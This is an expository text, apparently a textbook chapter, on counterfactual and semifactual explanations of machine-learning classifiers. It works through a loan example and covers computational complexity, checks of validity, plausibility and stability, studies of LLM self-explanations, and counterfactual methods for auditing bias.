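The table shows the three methods with the best average ranks. C2C-VAE is a neural network that learns how two classes differ and then blends the original input with an example from the other class. "Distinctness" means that the semifactual is clearly in its own class, and "robustness" means that a slightly different input would get a similar semifactual.

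| Method | Uses counterfactuals | Distance | Plausibility | Distinctness | Robustness | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Distant Neighbour | No | 4th | 2nd | 1st | 5th | 4th |
| C2C-VAE | Yes | 2nd | 5th | 7th | 1st | 8th |
| Local formula (Nugent and colleagues) | No | 3rd | 4th | 4th | 5th | 7th |

No method did well on every measure. Artelt and Hammer's method usually changed only about one feature, but it moved the input the least on every dataset. Methods that select real cases gave more plausible results than those that generate new ones. KLEOR was the least robust method on six of the seven datasets, probably because a slightly different applicant can have a different nearest unlike case.

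A counterfactual can be a poor guide to finding a semifactual, as in Ana's case. Her single-feature counterfactuals change her income or her payment record, because only those features could have reversed the decision by themselves. Her most useful semifactual concerns the loan, because changing the loan alone could not have reversed the decision. Starting the search from Fay leads to missed payments and misses Eve.

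### Two formal definitions

Several of these methods balance a large change against a small number of altered features. Theoretical work on how hard semifactuals are to compute uses simpler definitions. Alfano and colleagues define a semifactual as an input that gets the same decision as the original but differs from it in as many features as possible. In their example, a company rejects applicants only if they want part-time work and ask for at least $5,000 a month. An applicant for a full-time, on-site job at a lower salary would still be hired after changing any two of these three features, unless the changes were to part-time work and a salary of at least $5,000. That leaves two semifactuals, and Alfano and colleagues let the applicant say which they would prefer.

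Without further conditions, this definition gives a useless answer for Ana. She would have been refused even if she had earned 20 thousand, asked for 40 thousand, missed five payments and lived elsewhere. That changes all four features, so no semifactual could be larger. The definition works better if every change must be an improvement. Ana would then still be refused if either her loan or her postcode changed to its best value, but not if both did.

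Under the other definition, a semifactual is a minimal sufficient reason, which is a much stronger claim because it covers every input that shares the fixed values.

### How hard the explanations are to compute

A search is easy here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. It is hard if it is at least as difficult as every problem in NP, a large class that most computer scientists believe includes problems that can't be solved that quickly.

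For a linear model with yes-or-no features, finding the maximum change is easy. Alfano and colleagues rank the features by how far changing each one would push the score towards the other decision, then change them in order from the smallest push, stopping before the decision would switch. If each of Ana's features could only keep its current value or take its best one, changing her postcode would add 1 point, the loan 1.9, missed payments 3 and income 4. She is 2 points short, so the method would change her postcode and stop.

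Decision diagrams are flowcharts that test one feature at a time, and decision trees are a special case. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) work back from the end of each path to the start to find the smallest number of feature changes that alters the decision. Alfano and colleagues use a similar method to find the largest number of feature changes that leaves the decision the same.

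The table combines these results with others from Artelt and colleagues' survey. Most of them assume yes-or-no features.

| Model | Closest counterfactual | Maximum change | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Decision diagram | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Nearest neighbours | Hard | No result listed | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard | Probably harder still |
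| Several linear models combined | Hard | No result listed | Probably harder still |

Alfano and colleagues conclude that linear models and decision diagrams are "strictly more interpretable" than neural networks. They define interpretability by how hard it is to answer such questions, so their conclusion does not imply that a person could understand a linear model with thousands of features.

Finding the closest plausible counterfactual is hard even for a linear model if a neural network determines which inputs are plausible, although the search is easy without requiring plausibility.

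Approximate answers can also be hard to find. Artelt and colleagues studied Wachter's sum of a penalty and a distance for small neural networks, collections of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models with yes-or-no features. They proved that, if the common belief about hard problems is right, no fast method can guarantee a total within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. They proved no similar result for semifactuals, and little is known about features such as income that can take any value.

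These results describe the worst case, and Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that methods without guarantees often find useful explanations. The lender can still check that an explanation is valid, but may not be able to guarantee that it is the best one. If the lender used a neural network, it could truthfully tell Gail that it would have approved her for 36 thousand, without knowing whether she could have borrowed more. Artelt and colleagues suggest that some types of classifier may be unsuitable where people need the best possible explanation.

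## Checking an explanation before relying on it

Finding the best explanation can take a very long time, but testing an existing one is often quick. A practitioner would normally check whether an explanation is true before checking whether it is realistic, since there is no point in running the second check on a false explanation.

| Check | Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Share of altered inputs that get the stated decision | The classifier gives a different decision |
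| Plausibility | Distance to real cases, and a path to one | No real case is similar, or no path exists |
| Stability | Difference between similar people's explanations; share still valid after retraining | Near-identical people get unrelated advice, or retraining invalidates it |
| Multiplicity | Share that also hold for equally accurate models | The explanation depends on which model the lender chose |
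| Truthfulness | Agreement with an outsider's own queries | A query contradicts the explanation |

### Validity and unnecessary changes

The first check is to submit the altered input to the classifier and see whether it gets the stated decision. The test should use the figures the person will see, since rounding can make a counterfactual fail. It should also use the classifier that makes the real decisions, because some methods search a simpler approximation of it. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested one such method, ROAR-LIME, on wine-quality data. The method returned a counterfactual for every request, but only 73% of them were valid.

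Other methods sometimes return nothing. Kostrzewa and Zięba measure this by coverage, the share of requests that get an answer. One method, APΔS, ran out of time on about 10% of their breast cancer cases, but every counterfactual it returned was valid, so reporting validity without coverage would hide those failures.

A successful query establishes what Amgoud and Cooper call "weak validity", since it covers only the person in question.

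A valid counterfactual may also include unnecessary changes. Suppose the lender tells Ana that it would have approved her with one missed payment and an unflagged postcode, which gives a score of 4 − 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. The lender can test each change by reversing it alone. Restoring her real postcode lowers the score to 0, which is still an approval, so the postcode change was unnecessary. Restoring her real payment record lowers it to −1, a refusal, so that change was needed. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of an explanation that needlessly changes an applicant's gender. The applicant would think gender was a cause of the refusal even if the model did not use it.

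Sparsity and distance describe the size of the change. Kostrzewa and Zięba calculate distance by dividing the scaled sum by the number of features. They measure each feature's spread by its median absolute deviation, or by its standard deviation if the median absolute deviation is zero. With the spreads used earlier, a version of Ana's application with an income of 60 is at a distance of 0.25 from the original, and a version with one missed payment is at a distance of 0.5.

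### Plausibility

The simplest way to test plausibility is to measure the distance from the altered input to the nearest real case with the same decision. If Ana had missed one payment, her application would have been identical to Fay's, so the distance is zero. For an income of 60 with three missed payments, the lender would have to search its records for the nearest case.

A nearby real case does not support a counterfactual if the classifier treats the region between them differently. Suppose a neural network refused people with Ana's record at most incomes but, through a quirk of training, approved them between 43 and 44 thousand. It would be true that Ana would have been approved if she had earned 43 thousand, but no past applicant would support that explanation. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such a counterfactual "unjustified".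 A justified counterfactual is connected to a correctly classified training case of the same class by a continuous path that never crosses the decision boundary.

They look for unjustified counterfactuals around a person as follows:

1. Find the nearest training case that the classifier correctly assigns to the other class, and draw a sphere around the person that just reaches it.
2. Fill the sphere with random inputs and keep those that the classifier puts in the other class.
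3. Group the inputs that lie close together. The group containing the real case is justified.
4. Widen the search to see whether the remaining groups connect to other real cases. A group that stops growing before it reaches one is unjustified.

Between 29% and 81% of the tested cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The highest figure came from data on reoffending, where on average about 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The share of affected cases also depended on the model. On Boston house prices, it was 63% for a collection of decision trees and 29% for a support vector classifier, which draws a smoother boundary.

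Laugel and colleagues then ran three counterfactual methods on cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Depending on the method and dataset, 63% to 100% of the counterfactuals they produced were justified. The lowest percentages came from a small dataset of irises, while on the housing and reoffending data 84% to 100% were justified. The methods therefore avoided most of the isolated regions, even though they were not designed to.

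The loan classifier cannot produce unjustified counterfactuals as long as its records contain at least one correct approval, because its approvals form a single region. For example, an income of 60 with three missed payments connects to Fay's application. Reducing the missed payments to one raises the score to 2, and lowering the income to 40 then brings it to 0, so every step is an approval. But an income of 80 with five missed payments and a loan of 1 thousand would also count as justified, even if nobody like that had ever applied. The lender therefore also needs to check how close a counterfactual is to real cases.

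### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In images, the alteration is often too faint for people to see. Counterfactual searches can produce the same kind of input, because they also look for a small change that alters the decision. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent.

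Wachter and colleagues thought that adversarial examples differed from counterfactual explanations in two ways: they spread tiny changes over many features, and they did not represent possible inputs. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) reject both distinctions. Changing a single pixel is often enough to fool an image classifier, and some adversarial images still fool the classifier when printed and photographed. Browne and Swift argue that the difference is whether the altered features mean anything to people, so a change in one pixel's brightness cannot explain a decision the way a change in income can.

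Freiesleben objects that researchers have found adversarial examples in tabular data with meaningful features, and useful counterfactuals for images. He proposes a different test, that an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn as a 9, but no adversarial examples.

Freiesleben's definition is clearer, and it is easy to apply to images because a person can look at the altered digit and say what it is. It is harder to apply to loans because nobody knows whether an imaginary applicant would repay, so there may be no correct answer to compare with the classifier's. A practitioner can then ask someone who knows the subject whether the change is a sensible reason for a different decision. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two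 more pets than she has. The number of pets is a meaningful feature, but it should not affect the loan decision. Such a counterfactual is poor advice, but a developer can learn from it that something is wrong with the model.

Testing for a connection to real cases may not catch these inputs. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples pass it.

### Stability for similar people

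*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for keeping counterfactuals reliable in four cases: when the input changes, when the model changes, when people make small errors in carrying out the advice, and when several models are equally good.

To measure stability under input changes, a developer makes small changes to an input, generates a new explanation for each, and averages their distances from the original explanation. Suppose the lender always gives the closest counterfactual that changes one feature, using the scaled sum. An applicant with an income of 60, a loan of 30, four missed payments and a flagged postcode would be told that an income of 80 was enough. An otherwise identical applicant with a loan of 31 would still be refused at 80, the highest income the lender allows for, and would be told to request a loan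 of 10 instead. A difference of 1 thousand in the loan request therefore changes the advice from raising income to borrowing less.

Both explanations are true, so instability is not always a mistake. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) notes that whether explanations should stay the same or reflect small changes depends on the use case. But the two applicants could reasonably feel the lender had treated them inconsistently. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) proposes giving several different counterfactuals instead of one. In this example, a loan of 10 thousand would appear on both applicants' lists.

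### Stability after retraining

When a lender retrains its model, even a slight change in scores can make a counterfactual on the decision boundary fail. If retraining lowers every score by 0.1, Ana's counterfactual with one missed payment falls from 0 to −0.1, and the classifier refuses it. Her counterfactual with an income of 60 fails too. A semifactual can fail when scores rise. If every score goes up by 0.1, "Even if you had asked for 1 thousand" becomes false, because that application now scores 0.

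A safety margin protects against this by requiring a counterfactual to score above the threshold. With a margin of 0.1, Ana would need an income of 61 instead of 60, and with a margin of 0.5 she would need 65. Missed payments come in whole numbers, so if only her payment record changed, she would need to have no missed payments even with the smaller margin.

A margin helps only if it is large enough for the way the model changes. Suppose retraining makes the model subtract 1.2 points for each missed payment instead of 1. An income of 61 with three missed payments would then score 6.1 − 2 − 3.6 − 1 = −0.5, so the margin of 0.1 would not be enough. A clean payment record would still score 1. Jiang and colleagues report that a high score may not be enough for complicated models, so some methods also require nearby inputs to score highly.

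Kostrzewa and Zięba generated counterfactuals for neural networks on four datasets and tested them on altered versions of each network. They made 25 versions for each of eight kinds of change, including new training data, a different architecture, and retraining from a different random starting point. The table shows the results for home-equity credit data, averaged over all eight kinds of change.

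| Method | How it seeks stability | Still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | It does not | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest real case | It does not | 83% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | Tests small random changes to the network's weights | 95% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | Tests a sample of retrained networks | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, lower threshold | Requires high, steady scores nearby | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, higher threshold | The same, more strictly | 100% | 1.37 |

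Across the four datasets, between 52% and 68% of Wachter's counterfactuals survived. Almost all of RobX's counterfactuals survived at the lower threshold, but they required roughly 1.7 to 3 times as much change. The higher threshold required even more change and added almost no stability, so a lender that sets the threshold too high makes its advice harder to follow with little benefit.

APΔS, which looks like the best choice in this table, was much less reliable on the breast cancer data. There, 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid after small changes to the weights, but only 11% did after retraining from a new random starting point. On average, the small weight changes altered about 1% of the networks' predictions, while retraining altered nearly 5%. A claim that an explanation is "robust" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of change, and a lender should test explanations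 against the kind of update it expects to make.

### Several valid explanations

Ana already has several valid counterfactuals from one model, and even the closest may not be unique. Other models can give her different ones. The models that are about equally accurate on the same task form a "Rashomon set".

Suppose a second loan classifier ignores postcode and subtracts 1 point from everybody. It gives all seven applicants the same scores as the first classifier, because they all have flagged postcodes. Their records therefore cannot be used to tell which classifier is more accurate. But if Ben's postcode had been unflagged, the first would have approved him and the second would have refused him. The explanation "you would have been approved if you had lived in an unflagged postcode" is therefore true or false depending on which classifier the lender happened to choose.

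The most direct measure of this disagreement is the share of one model's counterfactuals that hold for another. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's test on breast cancer data, only half of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method held for networks that differed just in their random starting point. Networks retrained this way disagreed on fewer than 5% of predictions on average across the datasets. Counterfactuals are much more affected because they lie near the decision boundary, where small differences between models change the decision.

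Feature contributions can also differ between equally accurate models, as Caraker and colleagues found. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures this by comparing the most important features for two models that make the same decision about the same input. According to the paper, a small overlap between these features does not prove that the models work differently, since the attribution method may have caused the difference.

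Jiang and colleagues describe three ways to deal with disagreement among counterfactuals:

- Prefer plausible counterfactuals, which are more likely to hold for other models but usually require larger changes. Many still fail.
- Search for a counterfactual that is valid for every model in a chosen set. One method guarantees this by combining several neural networks into one, but the search is computationally hard.
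- Choose the models and counterfactuals together, so that the chosen models agree on the decision and every chosen counterfactual is valid for all of them. Jiang and colleagues call this "argumentative ensembling".

Another approach is to reduce the disagreement between models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a method that finds inputs on which two models' predictions differ substantially and moves them closer together.

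The right choice depends on what the explanation is for. When the lender explains Ben's refusal, only the model that made the decision matters, so it would be wrong to leave out his postcode because another model would have ignored it. For advice about a future application, agreement between models is useful. Both loan classifiers would approve Ana if she had one missed payment, but only one would approve her if she moved and asked for 10 thousand.

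### Explanations supplied by the model's owner

The checks so far work only if the people running them can trust the decisions and explanations they are given. An outside auditor often has to rely on the model's owner for both, and the owner can manipulate the explanations. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies what an auditor can learn in this situation.

If the owner is honest and an auditor knows that a classifier is linear, one counterfactual can be enough to find out whether changing a certain feature could ever alter a decision. Yadav and colleagues prove this for the case where the counterfactual is the closest by straight-line distance and features can take any value. Ana's straight-line counterfactual in raw units changed all four features in proportion to the classifier's weights, so the auditor could see that postcode matters. The counterfactual chosen by the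 scaled sum changed only her income, which is easier for Ana to use, but the auditor would learn nothing about postcode from it.

Rules from Anchors help less reliably. In the worst case they are no more help than the decisions alone, but in a test on income data, typical rules cut the number of queries by more than half.

If the owner gives correct decisions but may be dishonest about the explanations, the auditor can still check a counterfactual's validity with one query. Showing that no closer input would also change the decision can be computationally hard. Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling inputs closer to the original than the supplied counterfactual. If the lender told Ana that she needed an income of 80, the auditor might try 70. An approval would disprove the claim, and the auditor could then search below 70. But failing to find a closer counterfactual would not prove that none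 exists.

An auditor can estimate a rule's precision by sampling inputs that satisfy it, if the auditor can draw them from the same distribution as the owner. For n samples, the probability that the estimate is wrong by at least Δ is no more than

2 × exp(−2Δ²n)

An auditor who wants 95% confidence of being within 5 percentage points needs 738 samples by this formula. Being within 1 point takes about 18,400, so telling a precision of 95% from one of 94% requires many more samples. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who expects dishonest explanations does better to ignore them and test pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature of interest.

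These checks fail if all the answers come from a single model other than the one that makes the real decisions. The answers would be consistent with each other, so no set of queries could reveal the substitution. An auditor who already holds some real decisions, such as the letters to Ana and Ben, might notice a contradiction. Otherwise the remedy has to be procedural, and Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries.

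### Language models that explain their own decisions

A large language model can classify an input and then write a counterfactual for its own decision. The counterfactual may sound convincing even if the model has not searched for an input that changes its answer. A user can check it by submitting the altered input in a new conversation, where the earlier answer cannot influence the result, and seeing whether the answer changes.

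*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted income, house prices or heart disease from two to four features. Each dataset contained every combination of values, so the researchers could find the closest true counterfactual and compare it with the model's answer.

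When Mayne and colleagues simply asked for a counterfactual, the answers were nearly always valid but changed the input far too much. All of o3's answers were valid, but on the heart disease data they went further than necessary by half the span of the dataset on average. When asked how a house would have to differ to be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. This is like telling Ana that the lender would have approved her if she had the highest income, the smallest loan and a perfect record.

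When asked for the smallest possible change, the models failed in the opposite way. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%, because the changes they proposed were usually too small to cross their own decision boundary. Across all the datasets, they found the closest counterfactual in only 15% of cases, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. For one model, 91% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the task, so unstable answers were not the main problem. Difficulty measuring distance was not the cause either, since o3 always identified the closest of four options in a separate test. Thirty samples of another model's written reasoning contained no attempt to predict its own answer, and telling the model to do so raised the share of valid counterfactuals only from 21% to 23%.

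Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models did much better. On film reviews, validity rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

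These results are consistent with the earlier ones because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how similar the edited text was to the original, not whether a smaller edit would have worked. A model can reverse a review's verdict by replacing every critical word without identifying which word mattered.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the important words before editing them. The edits then overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence. The researchers report that this step made the explanations less faithful, but their figures are mixed. Average validity was 63%, compared with 62% for the basic instructions, but it fell for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. Even when an explanation resembles human reasoning, checking it therefore still requires asking the model to classify the edited text again.

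Both studies used models that are now well behind the best available, so the percentages may be out of date. The test still takes little effort to run. If a model's own counterfactual fails the test, a developer can search for a better counterfactual by submitting altered inputs, as with any other classifier.

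## Testing a classifier for bias

A valid, stable explanation can still describe a decision that depends on something it should not. Suppose an auditor suspects that the lender's postcode flag is a proxy for race. A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that the law or the auditor forbids as a basis for decisions. To test the flag, the auditor can switch it from 1 to 0 in an application, change nothing else, and resubmit the application.

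Ben's score rises from −1 to 0, and the classifier approves him. Since only the flag changed, this counterfactual proves that the classifier uses it. The classifier still refuses Ana (score −1), but this semifactual shows only that the postcode did not decide her case, even though it lowered her score by a point. A semifactual about a suspect feature therefore cannot show that the classifier ignores that feature.

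With amounts in whole thousands, there are 14,640 combinations of income, loan and missed payments. The flag changes the decision for 2,020 of them, or 13.8%. An auditor who tested one combination at random would miss the effect about six times in seven.

The counterfactuals that a lender sends to applicants may not mention the postcode either. If only one feature may change, Ana would be approved with an income of 60 thousand or with one missed payment. Neither counterfactual mentions the flag, although it appears in one of her two minimal sufficient reasons. If every feature may change and the lender measures straight-line distance in raw units, her nearest approved application has two missed payments and an unflagged postcode (score 4 − 2 − 2 − 0 = 0), which reveals the flag. If the lender scales the features, the nearest approved application instead has an income of 56 and a loan of 16,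 which doesn't reveal the flag. An auditor should therefore choose the distance measure or test the postcode directly.

### How many queries an audit takes

Yadav and colleagues call two inputs a "responsive pair" if they match on everything except the suspect feature and the classifier decides them differently. The classifier is sensitive to the feature if at least one responsive pair exists. The simplest audit submits random pairs until it finds one. The number of pairs it needs is about

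(1/ε) × ln(1/δ)

where ε is the smallest share of responsive pairs that the auditor wants to detect, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing them. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 300 pairs, or 600 queries. The postcode flag is much easier to catch because 13.8% of its pairs are responsive, so 21 random pairs are enough for the same confidence.

Random testing works on any classifier and needs no explanations. It never wrongly identifies a classifier as biased, because a responsive pair proves the bias. If the auditor finds no such pair, the feature may still matter for a share of people smaller than ε.

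Explanations can reduce the number of queries, and the saving is greatest for linear classifiers. As the previous section mentioned, a single closest counterfactual can then settle whether the classifier uses a feature. This works because the shortest route from a point to a flat boundary is at right angles to it, and in that direction each feature changes in proportion to its weight:

change in feature j = −score × weight of j / sum of the squared weights

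For Ana, the squared weights add up to 2.02, so the flag changes by 2 × (−1) / 2.02 = −0.99. A feature with no weight would not change at all. The auditor also learns the relative sizes of the weights. Ana's flag changes ten times as much as her income, measured in thousands, so a flagged postcode counts against an applicant as much as having 10 thousand less income. A lender may not want to reveal these relative sizes, and Yadav and colleagues suggest using cryptographic proofs to answer the auditor's question while keeping the model private.

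A single counterfactual can mislead if the owner lies or the auditor is wrong about the type of model. For example, if a lender penalised postcodes only for applicants earning under 30 thousand, a counterfactual near Ana's application might leave the flag unchanged.

Rules from Anchors may save no queries, because a rule can be true and still cover only inputs whose decisions the auditor could already work out. The number of queries then grows with the number of features times log(1/ε). Typical rules are more useful because every input that satisfies the rule gives the auditor another decision without another query.

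For decision trees, the explanation is the path that an input follows. The auditor looks for the suspect feature on the path and, if it is absent, changes one value to explore another branch. In the worst case the number of queries grows with the size of the tree, but the averages were far lower when Yadav and colleagues tested whether trees used sex. In a tree with 1,030 nodes, trained on credit data, following paths took an average of 54 queries, compared with 905 for random testing. In a tree with 552 nodes, trained on census data, it took 9 instead of 299. However, a tree can test a feature and reach the same decision on both branches, so an auditor who finds sex on a path should still look for a responsive pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in sex and receive different decisions.

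### Which features hold each group back

A responsive pair proves that a classifier uses a feature, but not which groups lose by it. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, compare the counterfactuals of different groups. For each feature, their method calculates how much more often it appears in the protected group's counterfactuals:

(share of the protected group's refused members whose counterfactual changes the feature) − (the same share for everyone else)

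Goethals and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit bias. A model is explicitly biased if it uses the protected attribute directly, and counterfactuals that change only that attribute reveal this. To find implicit bias, the auditor trains the model without the protected attribute and checks which other features show a large difference between the groups.

Suppose the five refused applicants from earlier (Ana, Ben, Carl, Dan and Eve) all belong to a protected group. Switching the postcode flag alone would get everyone except Ana approved, so the postcode appears in 80% of their single-feature counterfactuals. If the refused applicants from the other group all have unflagged postcodes, the postcode appears in none of their counterfactuals, and the difference between the groups is 80 percentage points.

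Goethals and colleagues tested their method on Adult, a census dataset widely used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. Marital status was the feature most over-represented in women's counterfactuals. They leave it to policymakers to decide whether a model may use such a feature. For example, a field of study may correlate with gender but be too important to ignore in hiring. They stress that the result describes one model, and another model trained on the same data could rely on different features.

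Many lenders do not record race or sex, so *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) trains a second classifier to predict them from the other features. It measures how often a counterfactual that turns a refusal into an approval also changes the predicted sex or race. These flips were much more common for women and non-white people than for men and white people. A refused woman's data often had to look more like a man's before the model would approve her. This is evidence that the model uses proxies for sex and race, but it could also happen if men had more of a qualification that the lender may properly consider.

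### How far each group has to move

Burden measures the average distance between a group's refused members and their counterfactuals. FairXCluster's *State-of-the-art on Counterfactual Explanations* gives the formula as

burden(G) = (1/|G|) × the sum of distance(x, x′) over the members of G

where |G| is the number of people in the group, x is a person's input and x′ is their counterfactual. A higher burden for one group suggests that its members must do more to obtain the same decision. A tool called CERTIFAI applies the same idea to individuals. If a person's counterfactual gets closer once the protected attribute may change, the person has grounds to complain. In raw units, Ana's nearest counterfactual is 2 units away if her postcode is fixed and 1.41 if it can change.

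Burden averages only over refused people, so it can rise even when more people are approved. If only income changes, Ana needs 20 thousand more, Ben 10, Carl 5, Eve 2 and Dan 1, which gives a burden of 7.6 thousand. If the lender stops using the postcode flag, the classifier approves everyone except Ana, who still needs 10 thousand. The group's burden rises to 10 thousand, even though four of its five members have gained a loan. The flag had lowered the average by adding people who were close to approval to the refused group. Reports of burden should therefore always include refusal rates.

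The mean can also mislead when one person needs a much larger change than the rest. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example of ten employees whom a classifier has turned down for promotion. The burden is 2 for one racial group and 2.2 for the other, which suggests bias against the second group. But one person in the second group needs a change of 6, and the other four need at most 2. If changes larger than 2 are unrealistic, 80% of the second group can gain promotion, compared with 60% of the first.

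The method that generates the counterfactuals can also cause a difference in burden. *FACEGroup* (2024) points out that most group methods keep protected attributes fixed but do not limit the direction in which other features can change, so they may count impossible changes. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, add that methods may give similar people from different groups unequal advice, and propose one that builds equal treatment into the search.

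### Searching for affected subgroups

An average over all women or all men can hide a subgroup that fares much worse. FACTS, the method of Kavouras and colleagues, searches for such subgroups by testing the same change on many people at once. It calls a change an action, and measures its effectiveness as

eff(a, G) = (members of G whom action a would get approved) / (members of G)

Raising income by 10 thousand would get four of the five refused applicants approved, so its effectiveness for them is 80%. The method has three steps:

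1. Find combinations of features that are common among refused people in both protected groups, such as "married, full-time, clerical work". Take possible actions from combinations that are common among approved people.
2. Calculate the effectiveness of each relevant action for each protected group within the subgroup.
3. Score the difference between the groups and rank the subgroups from most to least unfair.

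Kavouras and colleagues offer several ways to score the difference. These are the main ones:

| Measure | Condition for fairness |
|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | The same share of each group can gain approval |
| Equal choice | Each group has the same number of actions that work for at least a chosen share of its members |
| Equal effectiveness within budget | The same share of each group can gain approval at or below a chosen cost |
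| Equal cost of effectiveness | Getting a chosen share of each group approved costs the same |

The measures of effectiveness and choice do not require a cost for each action, which is useful because it is hard to judge whether changing jobs takes more effort than working longer hours. Effectiveness can be measured by counting everyone whom at least one action would help, or only those whom the same action would help. The second version suits an organisation planning a single programme, such as a training course, for a whole group.

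On the Adult data, FACTS identified married people in full-time clerical jobs as a subgroup with severe bias against women. Moving to an executive job with overtime would have changed the prediction for 72% of the men, but no single action reached the chosen threshold of 70% for the women. FACTS therefore gives the difference an infinite score, and would have done the same if an action had worked for 69% of the women.

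A subgroup's rank can depend heavily on the measure. Among never-married white people aged 41 to 50 who did not live with family, getting married would have changed the prediction for 70.5% of the women, while no action would have changed it for 70% of the men. This subgroup ranked first for unfairness by equal cost of effectiveness, with the bias against men. It ranked only 2,950th by equal effectiveness, with a difference of 11 percentage points. An auditor should choose the measure and the threshold before seeing the results, since a search over thousands of subgroups will almost always find an extreme result.

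### Why switching the protected attribute is not enough

If a model takes race or sex as an input, an auditor can detect direct use of it by switching that one value and seeing whether the decision changes. If the model does not take the attribute as an input, the switch changes nothing, even if the decision depends heavily on proxies for the attribute.

The altered person may also be unrealistic. Where housing is segregated, race and postcode are correlated, so changing someone's race but not their postcode may produce a profile that few real people have. The classifier's decision about that profile is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

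One reply is to model how the protected attribute affects everything else. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed this in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group, with the effects of that difference carried through to their other features. In the notation of *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, the condition is

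P(y_s1 | o) − P(y_s0 | o) = 0

where o is what we know about the person and y_s is the outcome they would have had in group s.

Suppose that belonging to the protected group puts people in flagged postcodes and lowers their income by 10 thousand. If Ana had belonged to the other group, her income would have been 50 thousand and her postcode unflagged, giving a score of 5 − 2 − 3 − 0 = 0. The classifier would have approved her, so the refusal is counterfactually unfair. If group membership affected only her postcode, her score in the other group would have been −1 and the refusal would count as fair. The verdict therefore depends on whether group membership affects income, which we cannot confirm by examining the classifier.

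A developer can also use the causal approach to build a fairer model. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* describes a simple version in which the developer predicts each feature from the protected attribute and trains the model only on the differences between the actual and predicted values. If average incomes were 45 thousand in one group and 55 thousand in the other, someone earning 40 thousand in the first group and someone earning 50 thousand in the second would both count as 5 thousand below their group's average. This compensates for the difference between the groups, but Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that it can make predictions less accurate.

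Goethals and colleagues object that the causal assumptions are untestable and that the method does not scale well. They also cite the argument that discrimination law in several countries does not require a causal link to the protected attribute, so the test could miss discrimination that a court would recognise. The untestable assumptions seem the most serious problem for an audit, because a lender and an auditor could each choose a causal model that supports their own side.

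The other reply is to compare real people, so that no combination of features is invented. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, match each person with the most similar member of the other group who has the same recorded outcome, such as having repaid a loan. They measure similarity using only features that bear on creditworthiness, such as income and debt, and leave out postcode because it is a strong proxy for race. However, lenders observe repayment only for the people they approved, and experts may disagree about which features to match on.

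American courts face the same difficulty. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* describes the "similarly situated persons" test, in which a worker shows that an employer treated a comparable person from another group better. A federal appeals court acknowledged in 2019 that the test does not make clear how similar the two people must be.

### Same outcome, different reasoning

Popoola and Sheppard use their matched pairs to check whether a model relies on the same features for both people in a pair, even when both get the same decision. They calculate each feature's contribution with Integrated Gradients, the slope-based attribution method described earlier, using the same reference point for both people.

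In their example, the choice of reference income changes the comparison between two matched applicants. One earns $60,000 and belongs to a group with an average of $50,000. The other earns $62,000 and belongs to a group with an average of $55,000. Their incomes are $10,000 and $7,000 above their own groups' averages, so the model appears to treat the second applicant's income as less favorable even though it is higher. If $50,000 is the reference for both, their incomes are $10,000 and $12,000 above it.

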